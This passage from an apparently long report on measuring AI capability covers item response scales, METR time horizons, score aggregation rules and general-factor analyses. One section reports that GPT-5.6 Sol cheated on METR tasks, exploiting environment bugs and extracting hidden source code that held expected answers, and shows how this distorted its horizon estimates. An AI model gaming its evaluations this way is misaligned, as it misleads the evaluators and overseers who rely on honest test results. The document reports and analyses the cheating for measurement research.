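Model Z takes both tests and scores 95% on A, so its capability is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. It scores 48% on B, which puts it 0.08 below B's difficulty, so that difficulty must be about 3.02. Model X takes only A and scores 88%, which gives it a capability of 1.99. Model Y takes only B and scores 27%, which puts it 0.99 below B's difficulty, at 2.03. X and Y therefore have nearly equal estimated capabilities, despite raw scores of 88% and 27%. Based on these estimates, X should score about 26% on B, which a tester can check.

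The comparison depends entirely on Z, the only model that took both tests. If Z had scored 97% on A, just two points higher on an easy test, its capability would be 3.48, B's difficulty would be 3.56, and Y would rise to 2.56, half a unit ahead of X. A couple of faulty answers in A's key could have the same effect. The result also depends on the assumed slope. If B's slope were 2, Y would be 2.49, and no single linking model could reveal the difference. A reliable scale needs many systems that have taken several of the same tests.

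Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The data alone cannot determine the zero point or the size of a unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add one number to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a number and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

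The fit is fairly good where there is enough data. The average R² (the proportion of the variation in scores that the statistical model accounts for) is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a system works out where an image was taken, so one number per AI model doesn't capture all the differences between them. Difficulty estimates are also unreliable for new benchmarks on which nearly every AI model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

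Each benchmark counts as a single item, so the result depends on how its owner groups the questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. A model fitted to individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmark owners publish only total scores.

### How Epoch sets the numbers on its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with a more convenient set of numbers. Epoch AI fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and stretches the scale to fit:

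index = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*(Sonnet)) / (*C*(GPT-5) − *C*(Sonnet)).

In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, so the 20 points between the anchors cover 0.84 units, and one unit equals about 24 points. On that basis, GPT-4 would score about 125. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The index has no maximum. Each new result leads to a refit of the whole table, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

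Epoch AI also calculates separate values for areas such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is only 155. Epoch gives a value for an area only when the model has results on at least two benchmarks in it.

### Placing people on the scale

A capability of 2.65 means little to anyone who doesn't know the other models, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the comparison. It treated each group as another AI model, using whatever published benchmark scores it could find, and refitted the scale.

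| Group | Members | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people working outside their own field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | Specialists at doctoral level and professionals | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts answering as a group | 2.97 |
| Top performer | Elite individuals | 4.53 |

On this fit, domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 is above them at 2.81. The order of the groups looks sensible, but the lab got it only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, including WinoGrande and the first ARC-AGI, because they are easy for people and were hard for machines. With all 38 included, average humans scored above the experts. Crowd workers had done well on common-sense tests that had high difficulty scores in the fit, while the skilled groups had mostly taken hard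 science exams and had few chances to show that they could do the common-sense tests too.

The lab then filled in some of the missing scores by giving the skilled groups 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, so missing data explained part of the anomaly. The rest may come from a real difference between what people and machines find hard, because a single scale assumes there is none.

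Most groups have only two to four scores. Among the technical benchmarks, the top performers' position depends on one leading GeoBench player and one mathematician with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals. The lab forecasts that AI systems will reach the top performers' level around October 2027, with a range of ten months, but that range doesn't include the uncertainty about where the level is. A commenter objected that average people are still employable even though the table puts them far below current models. The lab replied that it was comparing accuracy on closed test questions, not claiming that models could replace experts at work.

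### Elo ratings for tasks

Elo ratings can put people, machines and individual test cases on the same scale. *AGI-Elo* treats each attempt at a test case as a match between the solver and the case. It rates both across vision, language and action tasks, and uses the ratings to show how far current models are from mastering each kind of task.

The standard Elo formula gives a solver with rating *R* this probability of success on an item with rating *Q*:

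*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*) / 400)).

A model rated 1,500 has a 24% chance of succeeding on an item rated 1,700. After the attempt, both ratings change by a fixed number, say 20, multiplied by the difference between the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and the expected 0.24. If the model succeeds, it gains about 15 points and the item loses about 15. If it fails, which is more likely, it loses only about five and the item gains about five. Teaching software has long used the same idea. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), a study of an e-learning platform, describes how each answer updates the ratings of both the learner and the exercise.

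Mathematically, Elo is the item response model with the same slope for every item, and one unit of capability corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Elo needs only wins and losses, so the raw scores do not have to share a scale. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ranks the solutions to each open-ended programming problem and fits Elo ratings to the rankings. It includes old human submissions in the same tournament, after re-marking them with the same evaluator.

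Ratings can be compared only between models connected by a chain of matches. If one set of models has only classified images and another has only driven simulated cars, a rating of 1,600 in each set does not show which model is better, because nothing links the two zero points. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of data problems, allows direct comparison only between models that had the same tasks, tools, prompt and budget. A suite that covers very different abilities therefore needs general systems that attempt all its tasks, just as the invented example needed model Z.

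### Human completion time

METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a familiar unit. It measures the difficulty of a software task by how long skilled people take to finish it. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results:

*P*(success) = σ(*α* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the human completion time, *α* is the slope and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which its predicted success rate is one half. Suppose *h* is one hour and *α* is 1. The model should succeed on 88% of 15-minute tasks, 27% of two-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. A tester who wants more reliability can read off the 80% horizon, which is about 23 minutes here.

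The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's estimates as about four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the last has a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to find the point where its success rate drops to one half, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

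GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further problem, because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its usual harness. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

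| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks, which are needed to see where a strong model begins to fail. METR then had to extend the curve from shorter tasks, which is why the upper limit was more than a year of continuous work. Counting the attempts as successes removed most of the evidence of failure on long tasks. Counting them as failures is probably the most defensible choice for a suite, since the model did not do what the task required, but it may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly.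 METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The people who supply the times also affect the scale. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its other testers on maintenance tasks from METR's codebase. If the engineers' times had set the scale, an AI model's ten-hour horizon on such tasks would have been about one hour. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of testers is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Programs score all the tasks, none involves other people or agents, and few penalise mistakes.

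*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes the objection about realism further, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task that a system can complete. METR has begun to widen its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Human hours are a poor measure of performance on that kind of task, because the difficulty is judging what is worth making.

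Researchers can also convert between completion time and the item response scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 180 minutes, close to METR's own estimate. *BRIDGE* (2026) also uses model performance to predict human completion times, which would spare testers some of the expense of timing people.

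### Whether the intervals mean anything

Under the conversion formula, steady growth on Epoch's index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so the same AI models appear to improve at a constant rate on one chart and ever faster on the other. To decide which chart is right, a tester would need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every unit represents the same amount of the thing measured. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

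His simplest example is time horizons, which METR estimated at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes were equal units of capability, the step between those two releases would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that conclusion. Taking logarithms avoids it, but the choice to take them comes from a prior opinion about how large the steps should be.

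Item response models get their intervals from the logistic function. On that curve, a move from 27% to 88% counts as three units, and the same conversion applies to every benchmark after adjusting for that benchmark's difficulty and slope. Other curves can fit about as well. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line with flat ends had an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve. If the curve's shape can differ between benchmarks, the data determine only the order of the models. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but Lewis considers this an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

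Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had grown nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, and METR's horizons showed a similar acceleration. Changes in the tests may explain both results, so one may not independently confirm the other. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the first models trained to reason, and Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's suite also changes from one set of tasks to another at the point where a model passes about a quarter of them. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit it too.

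Despite this objection, any scale that rises with ability still puts the systems in the right order, except when they are close in ability or their abilities are very uneven. Large gaps are also fairly reliable. When Lewis replaced the models' values on Epoch's index with their ranks, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values, so the overall pattern barely depends on the exact intervals. One commenter on his post wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him.

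Predicted test scores also stay the same if a researcher stretches part of the capability scale and bends every benchmark's curve to match. In the invented example, X's predicted score on test B would still be about 26%. A suite can therefore use an item response model to estimate missing results and to compare systems that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Claims about amounts are much harder to defend than rankings. A builder can report that one system ranks above another or has passed a milestone, but has no good basis for saying that a system is twice as general as another or halfway to AGI. Averages across different abilities have the same weakness, because a ten-point gain in one area cancels a ten-point loss in another.

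## Combining the scores: averages, pass-all rules and profiles

A scoring rule is compensatory if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An average is fully compensatory, since ten extra points in mathematics offset ten missing points in memory. A rule that requires a pass in every area is not compensatory at all. Choosing between these rules therefore means deciding whether a general system is one with a lot of ability in total or one without serious gaps.

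An average is easier to justify for a sample of jobs than for a list of faculties. If the sample is representative, the average estimates the share of jobs that the system can do, and failing at one job doesn't undo success at another. But most jobs need several faculties at once, so an average over faculties doesn't estimate that share. It also lets a high score on one faculty offset a low score on another, which is reasonable only if the stronger faculty can stand in for the weaker one. This is sometimes possible, as when a system uses long inputs in place of lasting memory, but not always.

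### GPT-5's scores under several rules

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 ten ability scores, each out of ten. From highest to lowest, they are 10, 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, with the zero for long-term memory storage. The table applies five rules to these scores and to GPT-4's. The last column is an invented case in which GPT-5 gets 3 for memory storage and its other scores stay the same.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
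|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Median | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The mean counts a point in every ability equally. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth highest scores, so GPT-5's median would stay at 50% even if its four lowest scores were zero. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It rewards proportional gains, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10, and a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum depends only on the weakest ability, so it would stay the same if GPT-5 lost most of its mathematics score.

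Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores with equal weights, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Their account of intelligence fits a stricter rule better. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids settling on one degree of compensation by averaging over a range of them. The calculation starts from the generalised mean,

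*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how much compensation the tester allows. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. At 0 the formula's limit is the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores still more, and as *p* falls further it approaches the minimum. The coherence score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

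coherence score = ½ × ∫ *M*(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

Fourati worked from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, with a total of 58%, and obtained these results:

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The current scores, with their total of 57%, give about 23%.

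The geometric mean in the middle of GPT-5's row is 16% rather than zero only because Fourati replaces every zero score with 10⁻⁶, which keeps the formula from breaking down when *p* is negative. This floor adds only about two points to the coherence score, which would otherwise be 22%. But the coherence score is very sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its coherence score would be about 36%. Testers who grade these abilities by hand could easily confuse 0% with 1%. A memory storage score of 30%, the improvement Fourati uses as an illustration, would raise the coherence score to about 55% but the ordinary mean by only three points.

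A single zero also puts a low ceiling on the combined score. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets about 38%, slightly less than a system with 40% in all ten. That may be fair if the system has no lasting memory, but it seems harsh if the zero is only for slowness.

Fourati argues that high scores should only partly make up for low ones, because abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory holds back reasoning in people, and the weakest component often limits a complex machine. This is a good reason to distrust a high average, but it does not show which formula to use. Standard intelligence tests also add up their subtests, which does little harm because people rarely score near the maximum on some parts and zero on others.

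Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. This is now weak support. In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, and few people would think such a score showed nearly complete general intelligence.

Within each of the ten scores, high marks on some parts can already make up for low marks on others. GPT-5 scores 60% for hearing, with full marks for transcribing speech, two thirds of the marks for its voice, and none for phonetics, rhythm or music. The unweighted average of these five parts is 33%, and their geometric mean is close to zero. The 70% for reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean. Fourati therefore regards 24% as an upper bound. But applying a strict rule at every level makes the result depend on how finely the tester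 divides each ability, because a zero is more likely when there are more parts.

The rule can also decide which of two systems ranks higher. Fourati lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58% to 57%, but a lower geometric mean, 40% to 42%. The reversal depends on one test of reading computer screens, on which Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. On a set of hard mathematics contest problems, Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 1.0%. The geometric mean gives this gap the same importance as one between 80% and 50%, although a gap of 0.6 percentage points could easily be luck.

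### Pass-all definitions

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a forecasting question whose definition of general AI allows no compensation between its four parts. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine and the participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
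2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people, given suitable robot hardware.
3. Score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, at the first attempt.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a question from another forecasting site, requires that at least some humans can complete each part. The same person doesn't have to complete every part, and few people could, since that would include scoring at least 75% in all 57 MMLU subjects. The definition therefore requires more generality than an ordinary person has.

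The question was still open in late October 2026, so either no system could pass every part or nobody had shown that one could. The MMLU average is probably no longer a serious obstacle. In Fourati's list, the four models score between 89.1% and 91.8% on a multilingual version of the test, though the list has no scores by subject. The model car is a more likely obstacle, because a strong language model can do well on the other benchmarks without being able to control robot hands. The Turing test is harder to assess, since somebody has to organise it and recruit determined judges.

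A system meets a pass-all definition only when it passes the part that takes longest to achieve, so a forecast for the whole is largely a forecast for that part. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2032, and by late October 2026 it was November 2030. The dates alone do not show whether forecasters had changed their minds about robots, conversation or something else. People also disagree about whether the slowest part belongs in the definition. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills, so a system could score 100% on its test and never meet the Metaculus definition.

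When a definition requires a system to pass every part, one badly chosen part can exclude a system that should qualify. Metaculus has a companion question about "weakly general" AI, with a median date of September 2027. One condition is a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers now train models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten. Read literally, the condition could exclude a model that is excellent at mathematics. A faulty answer key can also exclude a capable system, because with enough errors in a single MMLU subject, even a perfect system would score below 75% and so fail the entire definition.

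Having many thresholds also makes a system more likely to fail one by chance. Suppose a system averages 90% on MMLU but has a true accuracy of 80% in each of its ten weakest subjects. If each subject has 100 questions, the system has about a 91% chance of reaching 75% in a given subject, but only a 40% chance of reaching it in all ten. A builder can reduce this problem by using fewer, longer tests, or by failing a system only when its score is clearly below the threshold.

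### Combining rankings

Some suites avoid the problem of unlike scales by discarding the scores and keeping only the order of the models on each task. Each task then works like a voter, and each model like a candidate. Voting has its own difficulties, as an example with three models and three tasks shows:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Memory | B | C | A |
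| Vision | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B in mathematics and vision, B beats C in mathematics and memory, and C beats A in memory and vision. Each model loses to another by two tasks to one, so a majority vote across the tasks produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

Such cycles occur in real results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one in the formal logic section of MMLU, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The voters were three measures taken on the same questions: accuracy, running time and output length. When they searched sets of three such measures, they found cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

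The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks that use only rankings. With at least three models, no rule can satisfy all these conditions:

- No single task determines the overall order regardless of the others.
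- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and adding a third model cannot change it.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible set of results.

Majority voting fails the last condition. HELM and several other suites instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over tasks. This always gives a ranking, but it fails the condition about adding models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. The models finish in the order A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A and B tie with ten wins each, and C has seven. Adding a model D that finishes behind B on every task but ahead of A on three gives B nine more wins and A only six. B then leads A by 19 to 16, even though the order of A,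 B and C is unchanged on every task (the paper misprints 16 as 17, which does not affect the result).

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because an average uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, and assumes that those gaps are comparable across tasks. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages by calculating what would happen if random answers replaced some of a task's correct ones. This moves every model's score towards chance but keeps the models in the same order on that task, so a stable benchmark should give the same overall ranking.

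They compared this stability with diversity, or how differently the tasks rank the models. Across benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measured changes in rank. In the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks gave very different rankings, mixing in random answers could move one model by up to 86% of the possible distance. In SuperGLUE, whose tasks gave mostly similar rankings, the largest movement was 33%. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models to a ranking of the best ones. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, partly because some scores were missing and had to be estimated.

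These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most disruptive mix, and the sample had only seven real benchmarks of the first type and eleven of the second. Whether the random answers are an irrelevant change is also debatable. They narrow the gaps between models on a task, which affects the average in the same way as giving that task less weight. If tasks measure different abilities, changing the weights should affect the ranking. The trade-off still matters for an AGI suite, which has to be diverse. Its ranking will almost inevitably depend on the weights, so its builder should publish the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights.

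In *Beyond Arrow*, a later paper, Gordienko and colleagues prove that majority voting does give a consistent ranking under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that the voters nearly agree. Another is that the models can be lined up, perhaps by size, so that each voter ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. With three measures of accuracy, majority voting gave a consistent ranking every time. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so in 81% of cases. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for cycles first. If there is one, the builder can report a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it.

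Mean win rates are harder to rig than mean scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it and has no effect on the other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the mean, 12 under the median or majority voting, and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, it needed 28% of the subjects under the mean and 78% under the win rate. However, under the win rate, adding an irrelevant model can change the order of the others.

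### One number or a profile

A single total makes progress easy to follow because people can chart it each year, use it in forecasting questions and remember it. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses GPT-5's total to describe the model as "roughly halfway to AGI", which would be hard to conclude from ten separate scores. But nobody has shown that equal increases in the total represent equal progress towards AGI, as they must for "halfway" to be accurate.

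A total also contains weights that many readers will not notice. If Hendrycks and colleagues had averaged GPT-5's two long-term memory scores into one and left out speed, as Google DeepMind's taxonomy does, the same system's total would be 65% instead of 57%. Equal weighting is still a choice, and the weights it produces depend on where the tester draws the lines between abilities.

A cognitive profile makes such choices less important and is better for diagnosis. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points, but the profile shows no gain in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. A developer can act on that, and an employer can see which jobs not to give the system. *A Definition of AGI* itself recommends publishing the profile because the total "could be misleading".

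Some systems can be compared without a total score. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in each of the ten abilities, so any rule that never penalises improvement will rank it equal or higher. When each of two systems is better at something, a profile doesn't rank one above the other. This is inconvenient for a league table but often accurate, because a buyer who needs speech recognition and one who needs mathematics should not use the same ranking.

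A profile still contains hidden weights, since each of its scores combines narrower ones, as GPT-5's 60% for hearing does. Readers may also average the scores themselves. A suite aimed at proto-AGI should probably present the profile as its main result, with the narrower scores underneath, and add a total whose weights anyone can change. The lowest score should appear next to the total, because an average hides it first. The total would lose very little of this information if all the abilities rose and fell together, but GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10.

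## Whether the tasks measure one ability or several

To find out whether abilities generally rise and fall together, researchers look at the scores of many systems, because two systems' profiles are not enough to show this. The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

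If this factor explains nearly all the differences between AI systems, a few well-chosen tasks will rank them almost as well as a hundred. If it explains much less, the suite needs tasks of every kind, because success on one kind would be a poor guide to success on the others.

### How to find a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher converts each column to standard units by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component:

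*G*(*m*) = *v*₁ × *z*₁(*m*) + *v*₂ × *z*₂(*m*) + … + *v*ₖ × *z*ₖ(*m*),

where *z*₁(*m*) is model *m*'s score on test 1 in standard units, *k* is the number of tests, and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are the weights, whose squares add up to 1. The component's share of the total variation is the variance of *G* divided by *k*. In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

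With five unrelated tests, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores. That share rises to 60% if the correlations between tests are all 0.5, and to 92% if they are all 0.9.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and each later component does the same. Even random numbers produce components of some size, so researchers often use a check called parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

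Many studies use factor analysis, which is closely related to principal components analysis. Principal components analysis treats all variation in scores as a sign of ability, whereas factor analysis allows for some variation specific to each test, such as that caused by an odd answer format (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

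Even a large factor leaves room for individual strengths and weaknesses. If it explains 75% of the variance on a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from the factor alone would still typically miss by about 10 points, because the unexplained 25% has a standard deviation of √0.25 × 20 = 10.

### What researchers found in AI systems

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published one of the largest studies in 2024, using open models from a public leaderboard. According to Kearns, they tried to sort the tests into abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the scores did not fit that division. They found a general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both analysed scores from Artificial Analysis.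 Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' reports, and Shi and colleagues used scores from their own runs.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 models at particular settings | 12 | 79% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models in one harness | 54 | 74% |
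| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

The lowest figure, Ilić and Gignac's 66%, is closer to the others than it looks. It is lower at least partly because factor analysis excludes the variation specific to each test. Their tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so by the formula above, the first principal component would account for about 75% of the variance.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of its benchmarks. The median is only slightly lower for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, than for pairs from the same category. Some individual correlations are rough, because a pair needed only five models in common to be included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the larger but less complete dataset behind the company's index, where the first principal component explains only about half the variation.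 That component still looks like general ability, because its weights are all positive and fairly similar.

A good way to test these results is to hide some known scores and predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, did this with a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which only 23.3% of the cells had a score. They hid half of a model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and got a median error of 4.6 points. Two dimensions worked better than one, and adding more made the predictions worse. When they used a chosen set of five benchmarks to predict a model's other scores, the median error was 3.9 points. This is strong evidence that many popular benchmarks give much of the same information.

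### Disagreement about the other dimensions

Researchers agree much less about factors beyond the general one. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it do well on agentic tasks, which take many steps and use tools, and badly on vision and difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

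Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a different second dimension, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web searches at the other. Their analysis therefore places mathematics on the same side as one kind of agentic task, whereas Epoch's places them on opposite sides. In Krakauer's data, the second component separates school arithmetic and short programs from advanced science and contest mathematics. When Shi and colleagues included several harnesses, the general component fell to 67%, and they attributed a second component, at 10%, to the harness.

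The number of factors also varies between studies. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's taxonomy, found three in the scores of 29 language models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found eight in 60 models, and notes that the count depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

A benchmark's total score may hide further dimensions. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses which SWE-bench Verified tasks each of 134 agents passed. Its measure of effective dimensions equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variation in the results and *k* if *k* components share it equally. The measure came to 7.9, although every task is a software repair. Some of those dimensions may be noise, because the measure does not remove chance differences between runs. The paper treats eight as an upper limit and expects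 the number to change as new agents appear.

After removing the general component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one kind of ability come at the expense of another. The average is weak evidence for this. Removing a general component with nearly equal weights leaves each score measured against the model's own average, so high scores on some tests must balance low ones on others. With five tests, that alone makes the average correlation roughly −0.25. The pattern of pairs is more informative. Contest mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

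### Later models are better at almost everything

A general factor can appear just because the table of scores includes both old and new models. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, has scores only for models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other tests.

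To remove this effect, researchers predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In Krakauer's data, this reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71, and the formula for equal correlations also gives 77% at that value. Zhu calculated the general factor's share of common variance, which excludes variation specific to single tests. This share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In both studies, parallel analysis still supported exactly one factor.

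The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because they are more capable in general. The adjusted figures are still more useful for a suite that compares proto-AGIs released a few months apart, because the improvement between models released years apart is obvious without a suite.

Krakauer also analysed models from each period separately, using MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test:

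| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
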